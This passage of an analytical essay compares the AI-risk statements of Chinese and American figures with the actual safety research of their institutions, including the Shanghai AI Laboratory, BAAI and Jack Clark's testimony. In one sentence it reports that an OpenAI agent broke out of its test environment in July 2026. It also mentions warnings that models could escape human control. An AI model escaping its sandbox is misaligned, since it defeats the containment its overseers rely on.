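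Low concern about extinction isn't unique to China. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 4,260 AI researchers worldwide in June and July 2024. Asked for their biggest worry, 3 per cent named an existential risk and another 4 per cent named alignment and control problems. The most common answer was deliberate malicious use, at 10.6 per cent. Only about 8 per cent of those who named a country worked in China, the questionnaire was in English, and fewer than one in ten of the people invited replied, so the survey can't establish what Chinese researchers think. Still, going by its results, a Chinese scientist who talks mostly about misuse sounds much like AI researchers elsewhere.

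All of these people answered before an OpenAI agent broke out of its test environment in July 2026, and many answered before AI agents were widely used. Opinion may have changed a good deal since then.

### Safety research at two institutions

Research takes money and staff, so an institution's research is harder to fake than its director's statements. Logogram compares the research of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which Zhou Bowen directs, with that of BAAI, which Huang has chaired. It describes the Shanghai laboratory as one of the most active centres of AI safety research in China, responsible for much of the country's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. It says that BAAI has not been a major producer of safety research.

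Huang's and Zhou's records suggest that signatures are a poor measure of sincerity. Huang signed the Beijing red lines and the pause letter, and has called for investing as much in dealing with AI's risks as in developing it, though he doubted that this would happen. IDAIS does not list Zhou as a signatory to any of its statements, yet his laboratory does far more of the work those statements ask for.

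The Shanghai laboratory's record on individual projects is mixed. Zhou has promoted a line of research called SafeWork as a way to make AI safe by design. Its best-known model, SafeWork-R1, learned from examples of step-by-step reasoning and then from rewards for answers that a computer could check. Logogram points out that leading developers already train ordinary models in much the same way. Other SafeWork projects deal with errors in AI-written code, false answers and the efficient use of computing power, problems that have little to do with losing control of AI.

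BAAI's record is probably better than Logogram's verdict suggests. Singer and colleagues list BAAI and the Shanghai laboratory among the CnAISDA members that have done substantial work on evaluating AI safety, and BAAI has worked with Singapore on attempts to make models misbehave. They also say that the quality of Chinese evaluations is sometimes unclear, and that some test for answers that embarrass the government.

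A chairman doesn't decide everything an institution studies, and Huang may have had little control over BAAI's budget. He also hopes that AGI will guard human civilisation and carry it into space. With those hopes, he could sincerely sign a warning and still put most of his effort into building the technology.

Zeng's actions match his words more closely. According to Singer and colleagues, the Beijing institute he directs appears to run safety tests on Chinese models.

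### An American example

Westerners who warn about AI also adapt to their listeners. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, testified at the same hearing as Mahnken, "Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". His first main point in *Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2025) was that the United States can win the race to build powerful AI, and his second was that winning will not be enough unless developers get safety right.

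Johnson then suggested to Clark that safety and speed were in conflict. Clark disagreed and compared AI to cars, which he said people buy because they have seat belts and airbags. He told the committee that safety was a way "to grow the American existing dominance in the market". Later he described Anthropic's goal as winning the race and making technology that people can rely on.

Clark was speaking to politicians who feared losing to China, and he presented safety as a way to win. A Chinese scientist who tells officials that development and anquan must advance together is doing much the same thing. If Yao had said in People's Daily that safety would help China dominate the market, many foreign readers would have taken it as proof that he didn't mean what he had signed.

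Anthropic's researchers have sounded very different elsewhere. In September, The Straits Times (2026) reported their warnings that increasingly powerful models could escape human control and lead to human extinction. But those were different people speaking more than a year later, and Anthropic's view of the danger may have changed by then. A proper test would compare Clark's testimony with what he was telling AI researchers in the summer of 2025.
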